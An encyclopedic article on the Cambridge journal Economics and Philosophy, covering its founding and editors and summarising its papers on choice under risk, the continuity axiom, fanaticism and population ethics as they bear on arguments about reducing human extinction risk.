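# Economics and Philosophy: the Cambridge journal and its work on risk, welfare and future people

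## What the journal is, and the argument its papers bear on

*Economics and Philosophy* is a peer-reviewed journal that Cambridge University Press has published since April 1985. Its articles deal with questions that economists and philosophers share: how economic theories work as explanations, what makes a choice under risk rational, when a distribution of goods is just, and how to compare outcomes that affect different people. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher then at Carnegie-Mellon University, and Michael McPherson, an economist then at Williams College, founded the journal and were its first editors.

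Over four decades, the journal has published many papers on risk, how to add up the welfare of many people, and what people today owe to future generations. These subjects all bear on the argument that a small reduction in the risk of human extinction can matter more than a large benefit to people alive today. The papers have mostly tested the assumptions behind that argument one at a time.

### Founding, format and editors

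In their *Editors' Introduction* (1985) to the first issue, Hausman and McPherson begin their case for a new journal with the decline of logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement has factual meaning only if observation can check it. While positivism was dominant, they wrote, economists were supposed to build testable theories and tell policymakers what their actions would lead to, and philosophers were supposed to clarify concepts and mark the limits of knowledge. Theories of justice belonged to neither discipline, because positivists took basic value judgements to be expressions of emotion. Hausman and McPherson dated the doctrine's final collapse to the 1960s. Philosophers could then return to substantive questions of ethics and politics, and economists lost the formulae they had used to dismiss philosophical doubts. Game theory had also raised new philosophical puzzles for economics,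 and a poor forecasting record had shaken the profession's confidence.

Papers that combined economics and philosophy were also hard to publish. Editors of economics journals could seldom judge a paper's philosophy, or even find a suitable referee, and worried that the paper would prove embarrassing. Editors of philosophy journals had the same problem with economics. The papers that did get published were scattered across so many places that their authors often failed to communicate with one another.

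Hausman and McPherson complained that economists writing on method too often produced "undisciplined musings" and that philosophers too often relied on caricatures of economic theory. They thought interdisciplinary writers were tempted to produce "work that meets the standards of neither discipline", and they meant to publish only papers that met the standards of both. Perhaps their most significant purpose, in their view, was to make people already doing this kind of work aware that they belonged to a common enterprise.

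The first issue carried six essays. Joseph Carens wrote on compensatory justice, Albert Hirschman on why economists should complicate some of their basic categories, and Robert van der Veen and Philippe Van Parijs on entitlement theories of justice, which judge a distribution by how people came to hold what they have. The other three were closer to the philosophy of science. Roy Weintraub wrote on how to appraise general equilibrium theory, Wade Hands on Karl Popper's account of social explanation, and David Levy on methodological individualism, the doctrine that social explanations should reduce to facts about individuals. Hausman and McPherson had also asked philosophers to comment on economists and economists on philosophers. According to the contents list at RePEc, an online index of economics research, the economist Hal Varian discussed the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of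 equality, and the philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed a book by the economist Thomas Schelling.

Schelling was also on the seventeen-member editorial board listed in the front matter of *Economics and Philosophy* (1985). Other members included Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, whose work shaped modern welfare economics, and Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work gave rise to much of the modern debate about future people. The journal came out in April and October, and a year's subscription cost an American library $45.

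The journal's publication schedule and price have changed. By 2015 it was appearing in March, July and November. According to its *About this journal* page, it now publishes three issues a year and all its research content is open access, so anyone can read it online for free. The open access policy covers research articles accepted from 26 September 2024 onwards, according to a notice on the journal's home page. Authors' institutions or funders pay the costs, and Cambridge waives them for authors who have neither.

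The 2026 front matter of *Economics and Philosophy* lists four editors: Maya Eden (University of Zurich), Antony Millner (University of California, Santa Barbara), Katie Steele (Australian National University) and Peter Vanderschraaf (University of Arizona). The journal's home page listed the same four in July 2026, but by September it no longer listed Steele. Hausman and McPherson are still among the advisory editors.

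### Rational choice in the early volumes

The standard account of rational choice in economics is expected utility theory. According to this theory, a rational agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility. A utility function measures how much the agent cares about each outcome, and a gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Two famous puzzles challenge the theory.

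In a common version of the problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, a person can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure million. Then they face a second choice, between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people go for the $5 million. No utility function fits both choices. Write u(x) for the utility of x million dollars. Taking the sure million means that

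u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from each side leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). The second choice implies exactly the reverse inequality.

Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite.

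Allais offered his problem as an argument about "the rational man", not about how real people behave, so he did not treat such choices as plain mistakes. Mongin (2019) stressed this in *The Allais paradox*, a historical study for the journal. The philosopher Levi (1986), in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, also approached the puzzles from a theory of ideal rationality. He held that an agent's assessments of expected utility may not give each option a single number, or even put the options in order. His reason, drawn from the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, was that points in dispute should stay open until inquiry settles them. Someone who has not settled how many black balls are in the urn therefore has no duty to act as if they had.

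That is a large concession, since it gives up the idea that a rational chooser can always rank the options. Thirty years later, Bradley (2015) offered a different explanation of the Ellsberg pattern in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, which the journal published in 2016. Bradley proposed that chances of getting a good may themselves have diminishing marginal utility, so that each further increase in probability is worth less than the one before, and that people who value chances in this way dislike being unsure what their chances are.

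Levi asked whether a single person must have definite probabilities. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, the economist Morris (1995) asked why economists give everyone the same ones. A prior is the probability a person assigns before receiving any particular evidence, and most models in game theory and the economics of information assume that all players start from one shared prior and differ only in what they have since learned. Morris found it odd that economists accepted personal utilities but resisted personal probabilities, since both come from each person's own preferences in the version of expected utility theory that the statistician Leonard Savage worked out.

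If rational people share a prior, then once their opinions on a matter are common knowledge, those opinions must coincide, even if each person began with different information. Morris thought this counted against the assumption of a common prior, because people who seem perfectly rational disagree in public all the time. Defenders answer that rational people with the same information ought to hold the same beliefs. Hanson (2006) listed Morris among those unpersuaded by that answer, then argued more narrowly that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Another argument for the assumption is that without it, a model could be made to predict anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting that argument, and looks for substantive results in models where priors differ.

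### The argument and its three assumptions

Hausman and McPherson remarked in 1985, with some irony, on the economist's gift for drawing "pungent social recommendations" from premises that seem "bland and innocuous". The argument about extinction has the same character. Here is an illustration, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that 10^12 people, a trillion, will live in the future if humanity does not go extinct. Suppose also that some project would cut the probability of extinction by one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is

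10^12 × 10^-6 = 10^6,

or a million. If the same money could save 100,000 people today for certain, the project still comes out ten times better. Reasoning of this kind is one of the main supports of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern in deciding what to do now. On the strong version of longtermism they are the main concern.

"Saved" is slightly misleading, because nearly all of the million are people who would exist only because of the project. One of the things in dispute is whether making a new life possible counts in the same way as rescuing an existing person.

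To get from the arithmetic to the conclusion one needs three assumptions.

- **Risk.** One should rank options by their expected value, however small the probabilities are.
- **Welfare.** One should add up welfare across all the people who might ever live, as total utilitarians do, so that an additional good life makes the world better.
- **Time.** One should not give welfare less weight because it comes later.

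All three assumptions can sound harmless, but rejecting any one of them can make saving 100,000 people now the better choice. Someone who treats any probability below one in 100,000 as zero would give the project no value, though they would have to explain what is special about that threshold. Someone who accepts expected value but counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive would expect the project to save about 8,000 lives, far fewer than 100,000. Someone who counts future people might still discount their welfare by 1% a year. If the trillion lives all lay a thousand years ahead, that discount would shrink the million expected lives to the equivalent of about 48 present lives.

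The conclusion also depends on the facts. If there will be ten billion future people instead of a trillion, the expected number falls to 10,000 and the ranking reverses, even though the principles are the same. Advocates usually reply that the future could hold far more than a trillion people. That reply makes the argument depend more on its assumption about risk, because as the number at stake grows, ever smaller probabilities are enough to outweigh a sure benefit. The extreme form of this view is fanaticism, on which a large enough good outweighs any sure benefit, however improbable that good is. Much of the dispute over whether a rational person can reject fanaticism is about the continuity axiom, a condition on how gambles compare with sure outcomes.

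Levi's and Morris's papers raise a problem that comes before the question of whether tiny probabilities deserve their full weight. Suppose that experts disagree about whether the project cuts the risk by one in a million or by one in a billion. On Levi's view, a chooser is allowed to leave that open. The expected number of lives is then anything from a thousand to a million, and since 100,000 falls inside that range, there may be no answer to which option is better. If Morris is right that rational people can have different priors, one person could arrive at a million and another at a thousand from the same evidence without either making a mistake. Neither paper is about extinction, but anyone who relies on the argument has to say where the one in a million comes from, which is hard for an event that has never happened to humanity.

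### Limits of the journal's part

Much of the best-known work on longtermism and fanaticism has appeared outside the journal. No article title in RePEc's contents lists for the issues from March 2015 to November 2026 contains the word "longtermism", "fanaticism" or "extinction". A search of titles can miss papers that discuss these subjects under other names, but it shows that the journal has not been the main place for debating them directly.

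None of the titles contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" either, but two papers come closest to the subject. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) argue that a decision rule based on statistical predictions, such as an algorithm that grades exam papers, is unfair unless equally deserving people can expect the same benefit from it whichever social group they belong to. They use this principle to choose between rival tests of fairness for machine-learning systems. In *A world without work?*, which RePEc lists under November 2025, Vincenzo Alfano and Pietro Maffettone argue that even if machines could make everything at no cost, people would still pay for human labour, because goods that take scarce human time to make would still confer status.

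The journal has steadily published work on the separate assumptions, and its titles reflect this. In the RePEc lists for the same years, "population ethics" appears in five titles, "future generations" in three, and "discount" or "discounting" in three more.

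## Risking catastrophe for a small gain: the journal's decision theory

Under expected utility theory, any gain, however small, justifies risking a catastrophe if the catastrophe is unlikely enough. The theory would therefore recommend a policy that made an already very good world slightly better, even if the policy added a sufficiently small probability of human extinction. In three papers published in *Economics and Philosophy* between 2005 and 2022, philosophers asked whether a rational person could refuse such a policy however low the probability of extinction, and what else that person would have to give up.

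### What the continuity axiom demands

The part of the theory at issue is the continuity axiom. Write A > B for "A is better than B", A ~ B for "A and B are equally good", and (A, p, C) for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. According to the axiom, for any outcomes A > B > C there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which

B ~ (A, p, C).

Anyone who maximises the expected value of a utility function u can work it out:

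p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), applied the axiom to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Let C be such a catastrophe, B some fantastic state of society, and A the same state plus one extra minute of happy life for one person. Suppose C has a utility of 0, B a utility of 100 and A a utility of 100.001. The formula gives p = 100/100.001, so an expected utility maximiser will accept any risk of C below 1 in 100,001 to move from B to A. A smaller gain would justify only a smaller risk, but any gain would justify some risk.

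Many people think that no probability of C is low enough to justify the gamble. Stefánsson calls this the anti-continuity judgement: for some A > B > C, no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. This has the same result, because B for certain is always safer than a gamble that might end in C.

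One reply is that the example understates how bad the catastrophe would be. If C has a utility of minus one million instead of 0, the acceptable risk falls to about one in a billion, and the axiom still holds. Someone can keep the standard theory and still worry a great deal about unlikely disasters. Broome held in *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013) that such a chance may be the most important consideration in a decision.

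Another reply is that people ordinarily accept a small risk of death for a small gain, as when they cross a busy road to save a few pounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), thought this missed the point, because the question is whether someone who declines such risks must be unreasonable. They took more seriously the objection that a person who declines every tiny risk will in the long run forgo a great deal, perhaps to avoid a total risk that is still very small. They answered that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing would not be. This answer works better for crossing a road than for government decisions, because a government's refusal is usually a policy.

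### From one-dollar losses to disaster

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz were responding to the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argued in 2001 that the refusal conflicts with principles most people would want to keep. Temkin imagined a row of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls a dollar at a time to zero. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar can surely make up for a small risk of losing one. Temkin called the general principle "continuity for easy cases". It holds that if three consecutive outcomes are each only slightly worse than the one before, the middle one is exactly as good as some gamble between the other two. Yet to someone near the top of the row, no chance of an extra dollar seems worth any risk of destitution.

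Temkin claimed that these two judgements are inconsistent if one also accepts transitivity and the substitution of equivalents. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Substitution means that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good prize leaves the gamble's value unchanged.

The proof was circular because Temkin assumed that every outcome has a numerical utility and that a gamble is worth its expected utility. Those assumptions already imply continuity in every case, since any number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 7 is five-eighths of 10 plus three-eighths of 2.

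Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a better proof. Take five outcomes, a > b > c > d > e, and assume continuity between neighbours only:

b ~ (a, p, c), c ~ (b, p′, d), d ~ (c, p″, e).

Put the third gamble in place of d in the second, then put the result in place of c in the first. This gives

b ~ (a, p, (b, p′, (c, p″, e))).

So b is exactly as good as a gamble that never yields anything better than a and yields e with probability (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″). If all three probabilities are 0.9, the chance of e is one in a thousand. The same procedure works for a row of any length, including a million incomes.

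Strictly, this does not establish continuity for the extreme case, because the gamble can also end in b or c. Jensen proved a stronger result in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (2012), and Stefánsson credits the two papers together with deriving the full axiom from continuity between neighbours. For someone who values every dollar equally, the full axiom means accepting nearly a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything to go from $999,999 to $1 million. Jensen did not find the conflict troubling. He thought that Temkin had mixed two incompatible ideas of how value adds up, and that on either idea alone, one of the conflicting principles loses its appeal.

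Arrhenius and Rabinowicz considered which premise to reject, and regarded giving up transitivity as a desperate measure. One could instead deny that small steps ever lead from comfort to disaster, by claiming that there is an infinite gap in value somewhere between them. But on a scale of incomes, it is hard to say at which dollar that gap would occur.

Substitution is easier to doubt. Someone who values safety might think $1,000 for certain exactly as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. If each option depended on first winning a coin toss, the same person might prefer the chance at $3,000, since neither option would then be safe. This is much like the Allais pattern. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that the chain of steps can lead to accepting a risk of disaster for a small gain without substitution. Their result assumes that continuity for easy cases covers gambles as well as outcomes,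 and that anything exactly as good as a slightly worse thing is itself slightly worse.

They therefore attributed the problem to the principle of continuity for easy cases. Somewhere in the row an income stops being satisfactory, and a person just above that line might reasonably refuse to risk falling below it to gain a dollar. If the line is vague, the principle does not clearly fail at any particular step, so it sounds right at every one, just as removing a grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. This explains the puzzle well, but it makes one dollar matter a great deal. The person at the line would have to turn down a near-certain gain of a dollar because of a one-in-a-billion risk of losing one, while accepting ordinary odds everywhere else in the row.

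### The argument without independence

Substitution follows from the independence axiom, which lets a chooser comparing two gambles ignore any outcome that has the same probability in both. People who choose in the Allais pattern violate independence, and anyone who thinks these people are rational will distrust a proof that relies on it. Stefánsson shares this distrust and asked whether dropping the axiom would remove the problem for a decision-maker who, when no risk is involved, wants to maximise something continuous, such as lifetime income or social welfare.

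Stefánsson's argument ranks possible outcomes from the worst, O1, which is catastrophic, to the best, and ten outcomes are enough to illustrate it. Instead of independence, he used a principle called downward trade-off. It says that if the worse outcome in a gamble between two outcomes is made one step worse, some higher probability of the better outcome, short of certainty, will make up for the change. This is hard to deny if the steps are tiny, because probabilities can be as fine-grained as one likes.

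The chain starts with continuity between neighbours,

O9 ~ (O10, q, O8),

and downward trade-off then lowers the bad prize one step at a time:

(O10, q, O8) ~ (O10, q′, O7) ~ … ~ (O10, q*, O1).

Since being equally good is transitive, O9 ~ (O10, q*, O1), with q* below 1. For an expected utility maximiser with equal steps between the outcomes, the probabilities would be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Whether or not the decision-maker maximises expected utility, they are willing to swap the second-best outcome for a gamble between a marginal improvement and catastrophe, which the anti-continuity judgement forbids. If a similar trade-off principle holds for improvements in the better prize, the full continuity axiom follows for any three outcomes.

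To block the chain, Stefánsson defined a set of catastrophic outcomes and restricted continuity between neighbours to cases where the worst of the three outcomes is outside that set. This restriction is not enough by itself, because the chain starts at O8, far from catastrophe, and downward trade-off extends it from there into the set. Downward trade-off therefore has to stop at the edge of the set too, which rules out the step to O1 but still allows the steps from O8 down to O2.

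Stefánsson's last condition, distance continuity, allows that even people who hold the anti-continuity judgement might risk catastrophe for a large enough prize. It uses the number of steps from the outcome one could have for certain up to the prize, divided by the total number of outcomes. Some gamble between the prize and catastrophe is exactly as good as the sure outcome if and only if this ratio reaches a threshold. In Stefánsson's example there are ten outcomes, only O1 is catastrophic, and the threshold is 0.7. Someone with O3 would swap it for some gamble between O10 and O1, because (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7. Someone with O2 would swap it for some gamble between O1 and either O9 or O10. For someone with O4, no gamble between O10 and O1 is exactly as good as O4, because the ratio is only 0.6.

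These conditions are consistent with one another, so a person can refuse to risk catastrophe for a small gain without contradiction. But the willingness to gamble disappears abruptly between O3 and O4, even though the two may be almost equally good. Stefánsson conceded that counting steps is a doubtful measure when the steps differ in size. Some people would also reject distance continuity because they would not risk catastrophe for any prize, a position Stefánsson found too extreme.

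Much then depends on whether catastrophe has a sharp boundary. Extinction is more likely to have one than poverty is, since either someone survives or no one does. But the definition also covers the loss of humanity's potential, which comes in degrees, so the problem of the single dollar arises again.

Denying continuity also creates a practical problem, because the slightest risk of catastrophe can then outweigh a sure gain. Almost any large public project might change the probability of extinction in the fifteenth decimal place, and someone who follows maxipok would have to decide on that basis. Benefits to people alive today would matter only when the options carried the same risk of extinction. A person who rejects the standard theory by denying continuity should find the argument for reducing extinction risk stronger than its advocates usually make it, since even a one-in-a-trillion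 reduction would take priority over those benefits.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some prize is so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. It is easy to confuse with the continuity axiom, on which, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, there is some probability that makes a gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. That probability can depend on the outcomes, whereas fanaticism requires a large enough prize for every probability, even one in a trillion.

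Whether an expected utility maximiser is a fanatic depends on the utility function. Suppose the sure good is worth 100 and losing the gamble is worth 0. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability ε of winning, however small, some possible prize is worth more than 100/ε, and a gamble for that prize is better than the sure good. If utility can never exceed 1,000, a gamble with less than a one-in-ten chance of winning never beats the sure good.

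The chooser with bounded utility still satisfies continuity, because the formula for p works for any three utilities, and would still risk C to get from B to A. Bounding utility therefore doesn't help someone who objects to gambling with extinction for a small gain. It also creates a problem of its own, because when an outcome's utility is near the ceiling, extra good lives add almost nothing to it, however many there are.

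The main defences of fanaticism appeared in other journals. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, published in *Ethics*, Hayden Wilkinson starts with a sure good and builds a series of gambles, each offering a slightly smaller chance of a much larger good than the one before. If every step is an improvement, transitivity makes the last gamble better than the sure good. Anyone who disagrees must hold that at some step a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Christian Tarsney argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not form a cycle, clearly dominated options are worse, and any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney prefers to let some preferences be incomplete, so that a person need be neither a fanatic nor an opponent of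 fanaticism.

Wilkinson's series resembles Temkin's row of incomes, except that probabilities fall instead of incomes. A critic could reply as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz did, by blaming one vague step, but would then have to explain what is special about some small range of probabilities.

### Infinite values, infinite weights and rival models

Expected values cannot rank two options when both values are infinite. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible result adds 2^-n × 2^n = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Adding a dollar to every prize leaves the total infinite, so the standard theory cannot rank the richer game above the original.

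*Decision Theory Without Finite Standard Expected Value* (Lauwers and Vallentyne 2015) combined and extended two earlier remedies. Mark Colyvan's relative expected value compares options state by state and weights each difference in payoff by its probability. The richer game pays a dollar more in every state, so it is better by a dollar. Kenny Easwaran's weak expected value is, roughly, a figure that the average payoff will very probably be close to after many plays. Some games have a weak expected value but no ordinary one. Lauwers and Vallentyne aimed more to set out a framework than to defend it fully, and they accepted that some options would remain incomparable.

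None of this affects the example with utilities of 0, 100 and 100.001, since all those gambles have finite expected values. But suppose that humanity's future, if it survives, is itself a St Petersburg gamble. An independent extra risk r of extinction then lowers relative expected value by r times an infinite amount, and no finite gain can make up for that. Colyvan's rule would then support refusing the risk at every probability, without any special principle about catastrophe.

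A different way to depart from the standard theory is to change how much each outcome counts. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets a chooser give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would. List the outcomes from best to worst, and let P_i be the probability of getting outcome i or something better. A continuous function R, which rises from 0 to 1, turns these probabilities into weights:

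REU = Σ U_i × (R(P_i) − R(P_{i−1})),

where U_i is the utility of outcome i, and the probability before the first outcome counts as 0. With R(P) = P this is ordinary expected utility. With R(P) = P², the largest acceptable risk in moving from B to A falls from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200,000, so the chooser is more cautious but still has a price.

*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) lets R rise to infinity, as R(P) = −log(1 − P) does when P approaches 1. The worst outcome then has infinite weight. If two gambles have different worst outcomes, the chooser takes the one whose worst outcome is less bad, and so prefers B for certain to any gamble that includes C.

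Under Easwaran's rule, when two gambles have the same worst outcome, the rest of each gamble determines which is better. Easwaran compared an even chance of 2 or 0 with a gamble that gives equal chances of 2, x and 0. A risk-neutral chooser finds them equally good when x is 1, but with the logarithmic R they are equally good when x is about 0.83. The older maximin rule, which depends only on the worst outcome, ranks the two gambles equal for any x between 0 and 2. Under Easwaran's rule, improving any outcome makes a gamble better. The rule violates only two of Buchak's axioms, which are meant to prevent any outcome from having infinite weight.

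This reverses the verdict on small risks of catastrophe only if B is free of risk, and every real option carries some. If the chooser already faces a one-in-a-million chance of C, both options have the same worst outcome, so the infinite weight no longer decides between them. With the logarithmic R, the chooser will then accept an extra risk of about 1.4 in ten billion to get A instead of B. That limit is roughly 70,000 times stricter than expected utility theory's, but the chooser is again accepting some risk of catastrophe for a small gain.

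So far the probability of catastrophe has been a known number. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley 2024, printed in the journal's 2025 volume) deals with insurers who do not know it. A company that insures against hurricanes needs enough capital to keep its probability of ruin below some threshold. But the standard database of hurricanes on the Atlantic coast of the United States has only about 300 storms, and a Florida commission's 2007 assessment drew on 972 models. Averaging the models would produce a single figure, but the database has too few storms to show which models should get more weight.

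Bradley proposes arranging the models in nested sets. The innermost set contains the best-supported models, and larger sets warrant more confidence but give less precise answers. An insurer decides how much confidence it needs, which may depend on the stakes, and uses the smallest set that provides it. It then holds enough capital to keep the probability of ruin below a threshold (0.2% in Bradley's example) according to every model in that set. In the example, an insurer that consults three models has to hold about $10 million, while a less cautious firm that relies on one of them would hold $8 million.

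An insurer who follows this rule can accept a 0.2% risk of ruin, but every credible estimate of the risk has to be that low. Suppose a chooser applies the same caution to the move from B to A, and one credible model puts the risk of C at one in a million while another puts it at one in 50,000. The chooser should stay with B, because the second figure is above the limit of 1 in 100,001.

Caution about models can also count against spending money to prevent extinction. When experts disagree about how far a project would cut the risk, Levi's approach may not settle whether the project is better than saving 100,000 people today. If we instead judge each option by its least favourable model, and the lowest estimate is that the project cuts the risk by one in a billion, then with a trillion future people at stake it saves an expected 1,000 people, so saving the 100,000 is better.

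## Adding up welfare across people and populations

Nearly all the lives that a project to prevent extinction would "save" would otherwise never begin, so the project's value depends on how much an extra life adds to an outcome. A population axiology determines this by ranking outcomes that may differ in which people exist and how many.

Total and average utilitarianism can differ greatly on the value of human survival. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average lifetime welfare of 50, and that another trillion will live if humanity survives. On this scale, a life above 0 is worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than one with nothing good or bad in it. If the future people also have a welfare of 50, survival is worth 50 trillion units under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare. It is worth nothing under average utilitarianism, because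 the average stays at 50. If the future people have a welfare of 40, the average falls to about 41, so average utilitarianism implies that extinction would be better.

Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a critical level of 5, the trillion lives at 50 are worth 45 trillion units. But if future people have a welfare of only 4, each one makes the world slightly worse, even though their lives are worth living.

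### What each view costs

One objection to total utilitarianism is that it ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, if ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, their total is a trillion. If a life with a welfare of 1 is barely worth living, more than a trillion people with such lives have a higher total, so the theory ranks them above the ten billion. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) borrows Parfit's picture of such lives, which consist of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

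Average utilitarianism avoids the conclusion, because an average welfare of 100 is better than an average of 1. But it does badly when lives are terrible. If a million people have a welfare of −100, adding a million more at −99 raises the average, so the theory recommends creating these tormented people, which Parfit thought absurd.

With a critical level of 5, each life at 1 counts as −4, so no number of them can be better than the ten billion excellent lives. But this view implies what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad than people whose lives are good. Adding ten people at 1 lowers the total by 40, while adding one person at −20 lowers it by 25. A larger population can also count as worse than a smaller one even if everyone in it is better off. Ten people at 1 have a value of −40, and thirty people at 3 have a value of −60.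 The original problem remains for lives just above the critical level. Lives at 6 count for 1 each, so 950 billion of them match the ten billion excellent lives, and any more are better. A higher critical level would make those lives less drab, but it would also give negative value to more lives that are worth living.

### Ng's argument against Theory X

Parfit hoped that someone would find a "Theory X" free of such results. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in the journal in 1989 that no theory could meet all the demands Parfit seemed to make of it. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, summarise the proof that any plausible ranking must imply the Repugnant Conclusion or violate one of two conditions, Mere Addition and Non-Antiegalitarianism. Under Mere Addition, adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse. Under Non-Antiegalitarianism,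 a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

If 990 billion people with a welfare of 1 are added to ten billion people with a welfare of 100, Mere Addition implies that the result is no worse. The combined trillion people have an average welfare of 1.99. A trillion people who all have a welfare of 2 are equal and have a higher average, so by Non-Antiegalitarianism that population is better than the unequal one. It follows that a trillion people at 2 are better than ten billion at 100.

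Ng gave up Mere Addition. On Ng's "Theory X′", an outcome's value is its average welfare multiplied by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1),

where n is the number of people and k is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra person adds less than the one before. The view resembles total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones, and philosophers call views of this kind variable-value views. Ng held that with k close to 1, Mere Addition would still hold in the more compelling cases, where the added people are not much worse off than everyone else and the population is not already very large.

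Arrhenius showed that Theory X′ still implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If k = 0.9 and one person has a welfare of 100, adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, but adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The philosopher Theodore Sider had tried a different formula, which gives the best-off person full weight and each worse-off person less. It preserves Mere Addition but can favour inequality. With k = 0.5, two people at 100 have a value of 150, while one at 120 and one at 70 have a value of 155. Sider rejected the formula because of this.

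### Arrhenius's theorem

Since many people were already willing to give up Mere Addition, Arrhenius built a proof that does not use it. The theorem says that no ranking based only on welfare meets all six of these conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
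- **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number q, adding q excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding q + 1 barely good lives.
- **No Repugnant Conclusion.**
- **No Sadistic Conclusion.**
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.** An unequal population is never better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

To see the conflict, suppose there are four barely good welfare levels, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the Repugnant Conclusion is false, some excellent population A is at least as good as any population of barely good lives. Now suppose we add enough people at level 3 to A to pull the average below 4. The result is no better than a population of the same size with everyone at level 4, which is no better than A. So adding these people does not improve on A.

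Now consider adding only q + 1 people at level 4. Could that be worse than adding the crowd? If it were, it would make A worse, and then by Addition the crowd, who are more numerous and worse off, would be at least as bad an addition. So it is not worse. Writing ≥ for "at least as good as", we can now build a chain:

everyone at level 2
≥ A + q excellent lives + a multitude at level 1
≥ A + q excellent lives + one slightly bad life
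≥ A + (q + 1) people at level 4
≥ A + the crowd at level 3.

The first step holds because the multitude is large enough to pull the average below 2, and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is false. The second step follows from rejecting the Sadistic Conclusion, and the third follows from the priority condition. But the first and last populations are the same size, and everyone in the last is better off than anyone in the first. The last is therefore better by Dominance, which contradicts the chain.

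The proof assumes that of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good. Arrhenius conceded that the proof fails without this assumption. But he doubted that someone who cares only about welfare, and thinks different people's welfare can be compared, has any reason to call populations incomparable. His doubt is reasonable but not decisive, and the most developed replies to such theorems rely on some populations being incomparable.

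### Repugnance without Mere Addition

Arrhenius later used weaker conditions in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). One of them says that adding enough very bad lives is always worse than adding any number of good ones. In *Repugnance without Mere Addition* (Economics and Philosophy, 2026), Tomi Francis argues that this condition still depends on the appeal of Mere Addition. Someone who thinks that adding a huge number of barely good lives can make an excellent world worse may well think that adding them is worse than adding a few terrible lives.

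Francis therefore assumes only that a large enough population of bad lives, taken by itself, is worse than any population of good lives. Two further premises concern people who exist either way. The first is that helping enough worse-off people matters more than giving a small benefit to one better-off person. The second is that giving large benefits to enough people with barely good lives matters more than giving a small benefit to one person who is badly off. Francis also assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two welfare levels, and that a chain of improvements can't lead back to the outcome it started from.

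These premises lead to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion about additions. Given some unaffected background population, adding a huge number of barely good lives along with some terrible ones can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent lives. Anyone who denies this is led round in a circle:

1. Begin with a vast population of barely good lives. Make a minority miserable and everyone else slightly better off. If the majority is large enough, this is an improvement.
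2. Replace the majority, and some of the miserable people, with a smaller group who have excellent lives. Someone who denies the conclusion about additions must call this an improvement too.
3. Bring the excellent lives down to a bad level slightly above that of the remaining miserable people, and raise those people to it. If they greatly outnumber the excellent group, this is again an improvement.
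4. Everyone now has a bad life, so the original population of barely good lives is better.

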